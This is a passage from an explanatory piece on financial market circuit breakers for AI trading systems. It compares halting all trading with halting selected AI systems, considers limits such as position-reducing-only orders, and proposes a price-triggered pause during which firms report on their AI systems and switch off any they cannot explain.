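Breeden spoke of limiting trading as well as stopping it, and a limit might do less harm. One option is to let agents send only orders that reduce their positions, so they can close risky trades. In a crash, though, an agent that owns shares reduces its position by selling them, so this rule would allow the sales that push prices down. Another option is to let agents post waiting orders but not execute against other traders' orders. AI market makers could then keep buying, while AI sellers would have to wait for somebody to accept their price. A firm with an urgent hedge would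 also have to wait or send the order by hand.

### Everyone or only some systems

The two kinds of halt compare as follows:

| | Halting all trading | Halting selected AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information needed | A price | Which systems are involved and whether they are causing the fall |
| Buying and selling | Stop together, and orders can build up for an auction | Continue, possibly with fewer buyers |
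| Unfinished hedges | Nobody can complete them | Only the stopped firms can't complete them, while prices keep moving |
| Ways round it | Other countries and related products | The same, plus a differently labelled algorithm |
| Cost of a false alarm | Falls on everyone | Falls mainly on the stopped firms |
| After the restart | A faulty system resumes unless its owner has fixed it | Each system can stay off until a person approves it |

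A selective halt is fairer to traders who did nothing unusual, and it can keep a faulty system off. But if other traders know that several AI funds hold the same shares and can't trade, they can profit at the funds' expense by selling first and buying back more cheaply when the funds return. A firm that fears this would try to sell before the switch stops it, which would create a magnet effect of its own.

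Halting everyone is crude, but it works even when nobody knows the cause of the problem. The 2010 pause in futures helped even though the exchange didn't know who was selling or why, and even though the selling continued afterwards. With present records, a regulator probably couldn't identify the AI systems responsible quickly enough to stop only those. Selective stops are more realistic inside firms, which know what their own systems are doing and must already have kill functionality, and at venues, which can refuse one member's orders.

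The two could work in sequence. A price trigger would pause the whole market for a few minutes, and during the pause firms would have to report which AI systems had been selling and switch off any they could not explain. This would also deal with a weakness of existing halts, which end after a set time whether or not anyone has found the fault. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a firm that has rehearsed the task, though Knight Capital needed 45 to stop one router.
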